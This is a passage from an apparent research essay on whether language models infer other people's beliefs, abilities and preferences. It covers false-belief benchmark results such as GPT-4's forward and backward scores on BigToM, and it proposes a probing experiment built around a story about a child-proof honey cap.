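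The study covers one model in one maze, and concerns the model's own position rather than somebody else's mind. Its findings resemble the *SimpleToM* results, where a model could state what Mary knew but then predicted her behaviour as if she knew more. If the two failures have the same cause, finding a representation of Ruth's short reach with a probe wouldn't guarantee that the model used it when asked whether she likes honey.

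### From beliefs to abilities and tastes

Most of this evidence concerns false beliefs, and it only partly applies to competence and preference. A false-belief story contains everything needed to work out the answer. Adu saw the flower in one place, and nobody told him it had moved. Such a story also usually makes clear what the character wants. Ruth's neighbour knows neither her competence nor her preference, so he can only reach a probability that depends on his priors. A system could keep perfect track of who saw what and still have no method for estimating that probability.

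A standard false-belief question also requires a forward inference, from what someone has seen to what they believe or will do, whereas explaining a refusal requires inferring backward from an action to its cause. Zhu and colleagues report GPT-4's scores in both directions on BigToM, the benchmark that includes Noor's story. GPT-4 got both versions right in 97% of the stories when inferring a belief from what someone had seen, and in 79% when predicting an action. When inferring the belief from the action, it got 40%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the task told it what the person wanted. GPT-4o's inconsistent inferences about desires in ContainerWorld and MovieWorld also suggest that language models have trouble with backward inference.

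GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may have closed some of this gap. But a high score on forward questions about beliefs is still weak evidence that a model can tell why someone did nothing. Failures are somewhat more informative. If the word "thinks" changes a model's answer, researchers have reason to check "locked", "tried" and "can't", just as they had reason to doubt networks' high scores on familiar kinds of video after the networks failed on new ones. Those words may not mislead the model, though, because the effect of "thinks" may depend on how people use that verb.

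Nobody appears to have looked inside a language model for separate representations of what another person can do and what that person wants. The closest attempt is Yu and colleagues' work on controllability, which didn't separate skill from opportunity or include preference.

Such a test could use the story of the child-proof cap. Researchers would write versions covering all four combinations of whether Ruth can open the cap and whether she likes honey, and train one probe for each fact. They would then try the probes on stories about heavy boxes and high shelves that don't use the words "can't" or "unable". If the probe for ability still worked, pushing the model's activity towards "she can't" should raise its estimate that Ruth wants the honey she left, but should not change that estimate in a story where she hasn't yet had breakfast.
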